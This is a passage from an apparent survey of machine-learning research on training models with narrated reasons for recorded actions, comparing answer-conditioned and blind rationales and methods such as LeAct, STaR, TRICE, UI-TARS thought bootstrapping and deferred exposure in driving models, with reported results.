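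For programming, the narrator saw a reference program instead of an answer, and the team kept only solutions that passed the tests. The learner trained on 379 of these solved 58.8% of the problems in MBPP+, compared with 68.3% for its counterpart trained on blind solutions. The loss on a second benchmark, HumanEval+, was similar but less certain. The narrator again revealed the answer early, copying a fragment of the reference program in the first fifth of its reasoning in 13.0% of the solutions it wrote with the reference in view, compared with 1.3% of blind solutions.

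Multiple-choice scores showed no clear loss. The two Qwen3-8B learners scored 54.8% (blind) and 54.0% (answer-conditioned) on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions, they scored 37.6% and 40.2%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the harm is limited to tasks where the learner has to derive the answer.

But these learners had trained on mathematics, not on explanations of multiple-choice answers, so the result shows only that the damage didn't spread to a different kind of test. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In that study, a teacher model sees the correct answer, and a learner trains to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions. When given a wrong answer instead, the teacher argued for it, for example by writing that option A was correct and ruling out the others. The wrong answer came up four to five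 times as often with this teacher as with one that used a learned prompt instead of seeing the answer. The learner gained 0.3 points in mathematics from the teacher shown the answer and 8.1 from the one with the learned prompt.

### From answers to actions

A mathematical answer is only a stand-in for another agent's action, and some of these conclusions carry over better than others.

The filter's failure in mathematics also applies to narrated actions. Developers who narrate recorded actions often keep only the demonstrations that completed the task, or check that the narration leads to the recorded action. Answer-conditioned solutions pass the equivalent check in mathematics and still make the learner worse. The harm also occurs when one model writes the text and another learns from it, as in most narration projects. When Qwen3-8B was trained on solutions by models from two other families,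 it scored 14.8 and 10.2 points lower with their answer-conditioned solutions than with their blind ones.

The prompt probably matters here too. The prompt used by He and colleagues asks for the thinking behind a given action, much like the most harmful instruction in the experiment. The prompt in *Think Twice, Act Once* puts the need before the action, which is closer to the instruction to derive the answer and state it at the end.

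The size of the loss in the mathematical case doesn't carry over to narrations of clicks. The mathematical solutions were around 20,000 characters long and contained a lot of searching that a learner could copy or fail to copy, whereas a typical narration of a click is a paragraph. Choosing a button is also more like picking an option than deriving a number, and there is little evidence on picking options.

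Some learners' written reasons hardly affect their actions. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into driving models' reasoning about the same scene. The models planned nearly identical paths each time, as long as they still had a view of the road or data on the car's recent movements. If a model ignores its written reasons when it plans, bad narrations can't do much damage through those reasons, although they could still affect the model during training.

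### Blind reasons can hurt too

A learner trained on actions and reasons can do worse than one trained on the actions alone, even when the narrator wrote the reasons without seeing the actions. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on 18 datasets with and without reasons. The narrator, GPT-3.5, solved each question without seeing the answer, and they kept only the reasons that led to correct answers.

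Training on reasons lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets, though it raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets. On the task of deciding whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, accuracy fell by 9 points, or by 5 after Zhu and colleagues tuned the training settings. The pattern held on the subset of datasets they rechecked with three other small models and two stronger narrators.

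They then replaced each reason with a string of meaningless markers of the same length. Accuracy returned to the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the reasons had caused the losses. The team also read 100 cases where the learner trained with reasons was wrong and the one trained on answers alone was right. In 57 of them the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it made sense but missed the point, and in 23 it merely restated the question. In one illogical case, the learner was told that Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because one of them wakes up late, and had to decide which one. Its reasoning led it to choose Hunter instead of Jeffrey.

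Zhu and colleagues found losses mostly on easy tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues found the largest losses on hard ones. The two teams used different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of reasoning, and a bad way of reasoning does the most harm on problems that require a lot of it. Zhu and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. When the answer is fairly obvious, a learner that has to write a reason first gets an extra chance to reason its way to a wrong one.

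Reasons had a better effect on reliability. A well-calibrated model that is 70% confident is right about 70% of the time. To measure confidence, Zhu and colleagues had the learner answer each question ten times and took the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. They sorted the questions into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of questions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

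The calibration score measures the gap between a learner's confidence and its accuracy, and 0 is perfect. On GSM8K, the learner trained on answers alone scored 0.581, a very large gap, while the learner trained with reasons scored 0.037. The learner trained with reasons was better calibrated on 12 of the 18 datasets, including several where it was slightly less accurate.

Accuracy and calibration rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.97. On the line that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their results, training on reasons improves calibration unless it lowers accuracy by more than about 6 points, in which case calibration gets worse too. When a learner loses a lot of accuracy, its confidence is therefore also likely to be a poor guide to whether its answers are right.

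An earlier study, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also found mixed results. Training models to explain their answers could make them rely less on superficial cues when they had little training data, but tended to make them rely more on those cues when they had more data.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that training on incorrect reasoning can help a model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 4,600 long solutions by another reasoning model, then damaged the solutions in various ways and trained again. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

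| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

A learner trained only on failed solutions still got about two thirds of the benefit of training on correct ones. Replacing most of the digits, which produces statements like "1 + 1 = 3", did little more harm. But shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit, and using steps from other problems left the learner worse than it was with no training, although each step made sense by itself. These learners wrote things like "Case 2" without a Case 1. Li and colleagues conclude that a learner copies the structure of the reasoning and that individual facts matter much less. This has a limit,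 since performance collapsed when every digit was random.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested traces with false facts in question answering. One of their questions asks where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University. A correct trace gives the type of time relation and the relevant sentence from the text. An incorrect trace gives a wrong type and an irrelevant sentence, but ends in the same correct answer.

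| Dataset and learner | No trace | Correct trace | Incorrect trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time relations, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Time relations, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Time relations, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web search questions, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Web search questions, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple stories, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
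| Simple stories, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on incorrect traces led to better answers than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse answers in four, including the one with the largest learner. This is good evidence that correct traces don't guarantee better answers, but weak evidence that incorrect ones are harmless.

Bhambri and colleagues also compared learners trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning with learners trained on GPT-4o-mini's explanations of that reasoning. R1's own text produced the most accurate learners in every case except Qwen3-8B, but people found it the hardest to follow. They gave it 3.31 out of 5 when asked whether it helped them understand the model's conclusion, compared with 4.29 for the explanations. A narrator that makes an actor's reasoning easier for people to follow may be removing what a learner needs.

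### Directions through a different maze

The most extreme result comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), in which learners had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data included a log from A*, a standard search algorithm, listing each square it considered, the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. For a "swapped" version, the team gave each maze the log from a different maze but kept its own correct path at the end.

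Some learners were trained from scratch, and others were fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text. All the learners in this table trained on one type of maze, and the scores are the percentage of test mazes they solved.

| Learner and test mazes | Path only | Correct log | Swapped log |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same type | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| From scratch, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
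| From scratch, open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, same type | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

Learners trained from scratch did about as well with logs from the wrong maze as with the correct logs, and far better than with no logs. The Qwen3-8B results look quite different, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with this pattern. Qwen3-8B did worse with logs from the wrong maze than with correct ones on all five types of maze the team tested, and worse than with no logs on four of them.

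### Do the results conflict?

The harmful solutions in Lee and colleagues' study were all correct, and many of the helpful ones in Li and colleagues' study were wrong. These findings are compatible, and they show that a solution's correctness can't determine whether it helps or harms a learner. The failed solutions in Li and colleagues' study came from a model that had to search for the answer. A learner can copy that search even if it failed. A solution that states the answer at the start contains less searching to copy.

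The maze results are harder to explain this way. If the harm depends on structure, a log from another maze should be as harmful as steps from other solutions, but it wasn't for learners trained from scratch. The most likely explanation is that these learners had no useful way of reasoning to lose. When every log is irrelevant, a learner can also learn to ignore the log's content and work from the maze. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B could already reason, and irrelevant text interfered with that.

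A further experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They swapped varying shares of the logs in a smaller dataset. Accuracy fell at first, then rose again as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A learner learns better from logs that are always relevant or never relevant than from a mixture it can't separate.

Some real narrations give the actor's reasons, some give a wrong reason that fits the scene, and a few describe things that aren't there. The learner can't tell from the wording which is which. The partly swapped data are therefore a better guide to real narrations than the fully swapped data, but still an imperfect one, because a wrong reason that fits the scene is much closer to the truth than a log from another maze.

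Further training can repair some of this damage. A learner trained with three quarters of the logs swapped solved 60.0% of mazes, and one trained with a quarter swapped solved 64.7%. After Valmeekam and colleagues gave both reinforcement learning, the three-quarters learner solved 91.2% and the one-quarter learner 82.5%. But the three-quarters learner's written reasoning became less accurate over the same period. The share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 30.3% to 13.2%.

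## Can narrations be selected by whether they help predict the action?

Developers who narrate recorded actions get narrations of uneven quality and need a way to select the good ones. Checking that each narration leads to the right action isn't enough, because the harmful solutions in the mathematics experiment all passed that check. Another approach is to test whether reading a narration makes the learner more likely to predict what the actor did.

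### Reasons as a hidden variable

Statisticians call a quantity hidden, or latent, if it helps to produce the data but doesn't appear in them. Here the data contain the situation x and the action a, but not the narration c. A learner that writes a narration before acting could write many different ones, so its overall probability of taking action a is an average over all of them:

p(a | x) = sum over c of p(c | x) × p(a | x, c)

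The first factor is how likely the learner is to write c, and the second is how likely it is to choose a afterwards. Training can raise p(a | x) for the recorded actions without anyone knowing what the actor was thinking. But nobody can list every possible narration, so developers must sample a few. If the learner rarely takes the recorded action, most of the narrations it writes unaided will lead to a different action. A narrator that can see the recorded action finds narrations that lead to it much faster, but the sample is then biased towards text that relies on knowing the action.

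In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write a reason and an answer for each question, then trained it on the reasons that led to correct answers. When it got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a reason, and removed the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after training on its own successful reasons and 72.5% with the hinted reasons added. On school arithmetic, the hinted reasons raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

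STaR keeps a reason if it leads to the correct answer and discards it otherwise. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time and STaR keeps many bad reasons. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) identified another weakness in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. STaR's objective weights each question by p(a | x), the model's probability of answering it correctly. A question the model gets right 1% of the time therefore has almost no influence on training, and the model may not learn to answer it.

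The paper's own method, TRICE, maximises log p(a | x), which removes that multiplier. It stores one reason per question, and the first may come from a narrator that sees the answer. The learner then keeps trying the question without seeing the answer, and each new reason that leads to the correct answer replaces the stored one. As the learner improves, reasons written without the answer therefore replace those written with it. On 27 difficult reasoning tasks, TRICE averaged 72.8% and STaR 62.0% with the same underlying model.

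*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) applies the hidden-variable idea to ordinary text. The model samples several thoughts Z that could have led to a passage X, and gives each one the weight p(Z, X) / q(Z | X). The numerator is the probability that the model would produce both the thought and the passage, and the denominator is the probability that it would produce the thought when given the passage. The model trains on the thoughts with higher weights, then repeats the process.

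### Scoring a narration with LeAct

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, adapted this weighting to experts that act without explaining themselves, mainly poker solvers. The same model, Qwen3-8B, is both narrator and learner. It can't play or explain these games well enough to begin with, so the team first fine-tunes it on examples written by larger commercial models. LeAct then works as follows:

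1. The program gives the model a game situation and a rough summary of the solver's play, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". It asks why this strategy is best and collects eight narrations. The summary leaves out the exact frequencies so that the narrator can't copy them.
2. The model reads the situation again with one of the narrations but without the summary, and states how often it would take each action. The program repeats this for every narration.
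3. To provide a baseline, the model also writes four narrations of its own without any information about the solver's play, and states its frequencies after each.
4. The program scores each narration by how much it improves the prediction: Δ = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x). If the solver mixes several actions, the program averages Δ over them according to their frequencies. It keeps the two best narrations, provided their scores are above zero.
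5. The model trains to write the surviving narrations from the situation alone, followed by the solver's exact frequencies. It also trains to write these narrations when given the summary, which makes it a better narrator.
6. The new model returns to step 1, for up to three rounds.

For example, suppose a solver calls a bet, and the learner would call with probability 0.2 if left to itself. It then reads three narrations:

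| Narration | Probability of calling | Δ | e^Δ | Soft weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent often bets weak hands here | 0.5 | log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| This is the second round of betting | 0.2 | log(0.2 / 0.2) = 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The bet suggests a strong hand | 0.1 | log(0.1 / 0.2) = −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The soft weights are the values of e^Δ divided by their total, which is 4. In principle, the learner could train on all three narrations in these proportions. LeAct simplifies this by keeping only the best ones with a positive Δ, and here that is just the first. The second is true but doesn't change the learner's prediction, and the third makes it worse.

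### The factor LeAct leaves out

The soft weights in the example are not the exact ones. With q(c | x, a) for the probability that the narrator writes c when it knows the action, the exact weight before normalising is

w = p(c, a | x) / q(c | x, a) = e^Δ × ρ × p(a | x)

where ρ = p(c | x) / q(c | x, a). The last factor, p(a | x), is the same for every narration and cancels out. The factor ρ compares how likely the learner is to write the narration blind with how likely the narrator was to write it knowing the action. If only someone who knew the action would write a narration, its ρ is small.

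LeAct drops ρ, the part of the weight that corrects for the narrator having been shown the action. This can change which narration gets the largest weight. Suppose being shown the solver's call made the narrator ten times as likely to write the first narration in the example, so ρ is 0.1. If ρ is 1 for the other two, the exact weights become 0.14, 0.57 and 0.29, and the only narration that LeAct keeps has the smallest weight.

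Yang and colleagues drop ρ because it is difficult to compute, and argue that it will be roughly the same for every candidate when the expert's action has a high probability. Keeping ρ can also cause problems in training. When Phan and colleagues trained with the full weights, their model sometimes learned to write empty reasons. Each word multiplies ρ by a ratio that is usually below one, so longer reasons tend to get lower weights. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but the narrator then wrote almost what it would have written without seeing the answer, and added the correct answer at the end even if the reasoning had led to a different one.

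LeAct's checks don't establish whether ρ matters. One check compared two estimates of Δ, one based on the frequencies the learner states and the other on the probabilities it gives to each word. In 89% to 98% of the situations with at least one useful narration, the narration ranked highest by the second estimate also had a positive score on the first. But neither estimate includes ρ, so their agreement is not evidence that ρ can be ignored.

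The main risk of leaving it out is that a narration can get a high Δ by giving the action away. One example of a good narration is for a poker hand with the summary "Fold often; call sometimes; raise never." The narration's reasons are that the player's card doesn't pair the board and that the opponent's bet suggests a stronger hand. Its conclusion is that the player should lean towards folding, call sometimes and rarely raise. The learner might predict the solver just as well from that conclusion alone.

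Yang and colleagues tested for a related kind of leak. Narrations that contained the solver's exact probabilities had a lower average positive Δ than those without them, so the positive scores weren't simply due to copied numbers. But this test wouldn't detect a reworded summary. Deleting the concluding sentence from each narration and rescoring the narration would be more informative.

### Results in poker

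The team compared LeAct with behaviour cloning on the solver's frequencies and with expert iteration. In expert iteration, the learner writes eight narrations without seeing the solver's play and states its own frequencies after each. The program keeps the two attempts whose frequencies are closest to the solver's, and the learner trains on them.

The table shows how much a perfect opponent could win against each learner, so lower is better and 0 means unbeatable. For the three-player game, it shows the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy. Leduc is a simplified form of poker, and the version used here has extra cards to make it harder.

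| Game | Distinct situations | Cloning | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small deck | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, three players | 13,878 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Leduc, medium deck | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large deck | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |

Cloning did best on the smallest game, where the learner can memorise the solver's whole table. It was also slightly ahead with the medium deck, but the difference was within the variation between repeated tests. On the other three games, LeAct's score was at most a fifth of either alternative's.

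The table mainly measures how well the learners reproduce the solver's play in games whose situations they trained on. To see how they handle new situations, the team trained learners on five of the medium deck's ten card ranks and tested them on the other five. They compared the learner's frequencies with the solver's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. It was 0.716 for LeAct, 2.071 for expert iteration and 2.110 for cloning. LeAct was clearly closer to the solver than the alternatives were, but still far from it.

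Flop Hold'em, a larger poker game, has about a billion situations, so the expert was a neural network that approximates a solver. On situations held out of training, the gap was 0.0019 for LeAct, 0.0053 for expert iteration and 0.0145 for cloning. The learners also played each other for 50,000 hands. LeAct won an average of 0.060 big blinds per hand against cloning, with a standard error of 0.013, and 0.062 against expert iteration, with a standard error of 0.028. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes.)

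The paper also reports results in which each learner gives eight answers for every situation and the program compares them with the solver's to choose the best one. This lowers LeAct's score with the medium deck from 0.037 to 0.0008, compared with 0.002 for cloning. A player without the solver couldn't choose this way, so these scores show that the learner can produce very good answers but not that it can recognise them.

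### Results in block-stacking

The team also tested LeAct on BuilderBench, in which a simulated robot arm arranges cubes. The actors were the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The training data came from their successful attempts.

These recordings contain a single action at each step and no frequencies, so the team replaced Δ with a score for how closely the learner's action matches the recorded one. The learner's action gets 1 point if it has the right type, the right cube and a position within a centimetre of the recorded one. It gets less if the position is further away, and 0.1 if the type is right but the cube is wrong. A narration's score is how much it improves this match score. This follows the same idea as Δ, but it compares single actions rather than measuring probabilities, so the robotics results don't directly test the formula.

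On 26 tasks that at least one of the actors had solved, LeAct placed 35% of the cubes correctly in an average attempt, compared with 50% for expert iteration and 54% for the original model, before either kind of training. In the best of 64 attempts at each task, LeAct placed 89% correctly, compared with 70% for expert iteration and 82% for the original model. LeAct's training seems to have made the robot's attempts more varied but worse on average.

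On 20 tasks that none of the actors had solved, LeAct placed 58% of the cubes, compared with 48% for the starting model, 44% for expert iteration and 40% for cloning. LeAct averaged 35% on easier tasks, so the 58% is hard to explain unless it also comes from LeAct's best attempts.

### How much comes from the selection

The best evidence that Δ contains useful information is a comparison with random selection. Yang and colleagues took one set of LeAct narrations for the medium-deck game and kept one narration per situation, either the one with the highest Δ or one chosen at random. Training was otherwise the same, and the learner trained on the highest-Δ narrations was harder to exploit than the learner trained on randomly chosen ones.

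They also attribute LeAct's advantage over expert iteration to the scoring, but that comparison is less convincing because expert iteration already ranks narrations by how close they bring the learner to the solver's frequencies. LeAct subtracts a baseline from this score, but the baseline is the same for every narration of a given situation, so the order hardly changes. The larger differences are that LeAct's narrator has been given a summary of the solver's play, and that LeAct trains on the solver's frequencies while expert iteration trains on the learner's own.

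Another experiment with the medium deck combined each method with each set of frequencies. The score is again how much a perfect opponent could win, and the starting model scored 1.67.

| Method | Trained on the solver's frequencies | Trained on the learner's own frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (action-blind narrations) | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| LeAct (action-conditioned narrations) | 0.16 | 1.06 |

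LeAct was much better than expert iteration when both trained on the solver's frequencies, but much worse when both trained on the learner's own frequencies. So LeAct's narrations helped in combination with the solver's exact numbers, but they are not better in general.

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the narration fits the frequencies that follow it. In expert iteration, the learner writes both together, so they fit, and substituting the solver's frequencies makes the fit worse. When LeAct used the learner's own frequencies, 94% of the narrations just repeated the solver's policy. Without the solver's frequencies to correct the learner's remaining errors, training on these narrations reinforced them.

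In block-stacking, LeAct solved more tasks than expert iteration, whether the target was the expert's actions or the learner's own. With the expert's actions, it solved 21 of 46 tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 10 for expert iteration. With the learner's own actions, it solved 14, compared with 2. The starting model solved 15, so only LeAct with the expert's actions improved on it.

### Why knowing the action helped here

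Solutions written with access to the answer made learners worse in mathematics. In poker, however, narrations written with access to a summary of the action produced better learners than blind narrations did, provided that both kinds came with the solver's frequencies.

One possible explanation is that the mathematics learners could already solve the problems. Lee and colleagues used only problems that the model had also solved without seeing the answer, so every answer-conditioned solution replaced a sound one. The poker learner had few good explanations of its own to replace. Without training, even GPT-5.5 scored 0.799 on the smallest game, far worse than any trained learner. If this explanation is right, seeing the answer should help with problems that the learner can't solve alone.

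Some of the evidence fits. The hints in STaR helped GPT-J, a weak model. Lee and colleagues also found that models with higher initial accuracy tended to lose more from answer-conditioned solutions (correlation 0.76). But accuracy doesn't explain the whole pattern. After they controlled for it, the loss still correlated with how much more often a model stated the answer early when shown that answer (partial correlation 0.91).

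The most direct test goes against the hypothesis. Qwen3-8B lost 4.0 points of accuracy even when Lee and colleagues added answer-conditioned solutions only for problems it had failed to solve. A weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, lost only 1.5 points in the same test, but the added solutions also made up a smaller share of its data. Being unable to solve a problem may reduce the harm from seeing its answer, but in these experiments seeing the answer still didn't help.

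LeAct's selection step probably isn't what prevents the harm either. A mathematical solution that states the answer in its first line would have a high Δ, because it makes the answer very easy to predict. Selecting by Δ would therefore tend to keep the solutions that did the most damage. Including the missing factor ρ would lower their scores, because a learner that doesn't know the answer seldom starts by stating it.

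The difference more likely comes from the prompt and the task. LeAct's prompt gives the narrator only a rough summary, not exact frequencies to argue towards, although a trained narrator sometimes writes those frequencies from memory. Poker narrations are also short and don't contain the calculation that produced the solver's numbers. The learner can get those numbers from the training targets, as it does in cloning. A mathematics learner has to find the answer to a new problem by working through it in writing, so it loses much more if its training text contains less searching. This would also explain why LeAct did so badly when it trained on the learner's own frequencies.

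### What Δ measures

Δ measures how useful a narration is to a particular learner at a particular time. In the worked example, the first narration raised the probability of calling from 0.2 to 0.5. If later training raises the learner's probability of calling without the narration to 0.5, and adding the narration no longer changes it, Δ falls to 0 and LeAct discards the narration, even though the solver and the truth of the narration have not changed.

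A false narration can also score as well as a true one. For example, the claim that the opponent often bets weak hands might make the learner call, even if the solver's decision depended on something else, because texts about poker link bluffing with calling. LeAct doesn't test for this by changing the game and rerunning the solver, so a positive Δ isn't evidence that a narration is faithful to the solver.

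Δ resembles simulatability gain, since both compare predictions with and without an explanation. But the observers in the study by Mayne and colleagues predicted the answer to a new question, while LeAct's learner predicts the action the narrator had just been told. If LeAct scored a narration by how well it predicted the solver's play in similar situations, giving away one action would raise the score less, and we could learn more about the solver from a high score.

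### Testing an explanation on a planner

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, test an explanation on a model of the actor instead of on the learner. Their robot watches a person carry out a task by remote control one to three times and must infer what the person was trying to do. A vision-language model proposes explanations as short computer programs that specify goals, their order and any constraints. The system then estimates how likely a planner with those goals would be to act as the person did.

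The planner is approximately rational. It chooses a plan with probability proportional to e^(−βF), where F measures how undesirable the plan is to carry out overall. Plans with lower F are therefore more likely, and β controls how strongly the planner prefers them. The system compares the demonstrated plan with others that would have achieved the same goals. For example, a detour is evidence that the person wanted to stop somewhere on the way only if a direct route would otherwise have been better.

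The system also gives higher scores to explanations that account for details. Suppose a person keeps a mug upright while putting it on a coaster, and only one in twenty of the planner's efficient ways of moving the mug would keep it upright by chance. "Put the mug on the coaster, keeping it upright" then makes the demonstration about twenty times as likely as "put the mug on the coaster" does. The vision-language model receives the scores, revises its programs and tries again.

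The researchers compared this system with a version in which the vision-language model revised its programs without scores from the planner. In simulated tasks that involved moving objects to particular places, the full system succeeded in 58.9% of new scenes after three demonstrations, and the version without scores succeeded in 22.4%. On harder tasks that also involved conditions or counting, the rates were 24.0% and 14.5%.

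The full system identified the person's intention in three of four long tasks with a real robot arm, while the version without scores identified it in none. After three demonstrations, the full system's plans were correct in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. These figures leave out physical failures such as dropped objects.

This method comes closer to testing the actor's reasons than Δ does. A program scores well if it would lead a rational agent to behave as the person did, whether or not the learner finds it helpful. The researchers also knew the intended tasks, so they could check the explanations directly. With one demonstration, a program that listed exactly where each object ended up might still fit very well, just as a poker narration can reveal the action. More demonstrations with different objects and layouts make this harder, because one program has to explain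 them all.

The planner is still only a model of the person. The method assumes that people usually choose effective plans with few drawbacks, and that the researchers have included the right drawbacks in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring goals requires normative assumptions like these. If the person carried the mug upright out of habit, the planner would treat this as a constraint on the task. And if the vision-language model never proposes the real intention, no score can select it.

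## Can narrations be written without letting the action dictate the reasons?

In LeAct, a narrator that knows the solver's play writes narrations, and LeAct then chooses among them. Other developers change how the narrations are written. Some hide the action until the narrator has given its reasons. Others show the action but restrict which reasons the narrator may use, or let it reject the action. A few developers don't train on anyone else's explanations and instead reward the learner for reasoning its own way to the right action.

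### Sampling thoughts without the action

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, trained a computer-use agent on recordings that mostly lacked reasons. They first added thoughts with ActRe, but concluded that such thoughts may fit the action only superficially, because a narrator that knows the action can bend the thought towards it. They therefore added a second procedure, thought bootstrapping:

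1. An early version of UI-TARS sees the task, the earlier steps and the current screen, but not the recorded action.
2. It writes a thought and then chooses an action. It does this several times.
3. The program compares each chosen action with the recorded one and keeps a thought that led to a match.

For the annotator who copied "Travelers" and then clicked on a search box, one sampled thought might be to look the word up, followed by a click on the box. Another might be to go back and check the document, followed by a click on a different tab. The program would keep the first thought.

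This procedure largely removes the problem that LeAct's missing factor ρ was meant to correct. An early version of the learner writes every thought blind, so ρ is close to 1. The thoughts that survive follow the distribution

p(c | x, a) = p(c | x) × p(a | x, c) / p(a | x)

A thought c therefore survives in proportion to how often the model writes it and how often it leads to the recorded action a.

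But a matching action doesn't show that the actor had the same reason. Suppose a model writes 1,000 thoughts about the car that braked on a city street. It gives the pedestrian as the reason in 600, the traffic light in 300 and the van in 100, and each reason leads it to brake 90% of the time. The program keeps 540 thoughts about the pedestrian, 270 about the light and 90 about the van. If the driver was responding to the light, 630 of those 900 thoughts are false. Keeping only the matches leaves the proportions unchanged, just as seeing the car brake left the narrator's probabilities unchanged.

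The early version of UI-TARS may also have picked up habits from the ActRe thoughts it was trained on. Lee and colleagues found that a learner trained on answer-conditioned solutions stated its answers early even when it had to work them out. Hiding the action from the model while it writes wouldn't remove a habit like that.

### Losing the hard steps

Blind sampling finds thoughts most easily for steps the model can already do. If the model chooses the recorded action with probability p, the chance of at least one match in k attempts is

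1 − (1 − p)^k

With ten attempts, the chance of at least one match is 99.9% for a step the model gets right half the time, but only 18% for a step it gets right 2% of the time. Steps without a match must either keep their action-conditioned thoughts or have none, and these are the steps where the learner most needs help.

A filter in *GUI-Libra* has a similar bias. To remove recording errors, such as clicks with the wrong coordinates, *GUI-Libra* had a small model predict each recorded action ten times and discarded the step if fewer than three predictions matched. However, the filter doesn't distinguish wrong actions from correct ones that the model rarely predicts. If the model has a 10% chance of predicting an action, the step has only a 7% chance of being kept, compared with about 95% if the model has a 50% chance. This filter and a check on the click positions together reduced 170,000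 steps to 81,000.

The data is also biased towards the start of each task. Many recordings begin on the same phone home screen or a common web page, so it contains many similar early steps. Yang and colleagues removed some of these steps and some of the phone data before reinforcement learning, which left 40,000 steps.

A mismatch with the recorded action is weak evidence against a thought. A person who has typed a search can press Enter or click the search button, but the recording contains only one. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability, meaning that an action that matches a correct recording is valid, but one that differs may be valid too. Blind sampling therefore discards some sound thoughts because they led to a different action that would also have worked.

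### Deciding before the options appear

In driving, two paths that differ by a few centimetres can express the same decision, so a program can't just check for an exact match. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* turns the problem into a multiple-choice question. One option is close to the path the car took, and the others are similar paths chosen to be hard to tell apart from it. All the options come from a library of 8,192 typical paths, built by grouping about 489,000 recorded ones.

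The learner answers in two turns:

1. It sees camera images of the last moments, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction. It reasons about the scene and commits to a decision, such as slowing down behind a stopped vehicle.
2. The candidate paths appear. The learner has to treat its decision as binding and pick the path that comes closest to it.

The reward in reinforcement learning is

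R = (1 if the path is correct, otherwise 0) × (weighted share of the rubric that the reasoning satisfies)

A separate model writes the rubric for each scene in advance, without access to the recorded path. For example, a rubric might give 3 points for noticing a stopped lorry, 2 for an oncoming car and 1 for a wet road. A learner that picks the correct path and mentions the lorry and the wet road scores 4/6, or 0.67. It scores 0 if it picks the wrong path, however good its reasoning.

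To test the order of events, the researchers compared this method with joint exposure, in which the learner sees the scene and the candidate paths together. Both methods had the same token limit. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in 500 difficult scenes.

| Model and training | Joint exposure | Deferred exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no training | 28.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no training | 34.0 | 65.6 |
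| Qwen3-VL-8B, reward for the correct path only | 61.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reward for the correct path only | 72.3 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, copying a larger model's responses | 64.0 | 82.4 |

Deferred exposure was better in every comparison. With joint exposure, seeing the options made the learner's choices worse, even though it didn't know which path was correct.

Deferring the options had less effect on the reasoning itself. When the reward covered only the correct path, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.428 for causal faithfulness with joint exposure and 0.442 with deferred exposure. Adding the rubric to the reward raised the score to 0.658. The score is another language model's judgement of whether the scene supports the reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the driver's real reasons. If the rubric describes the scene incorrectly, the model will also learn that mistake, because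 the judge that applies the rubric during training receives only text.

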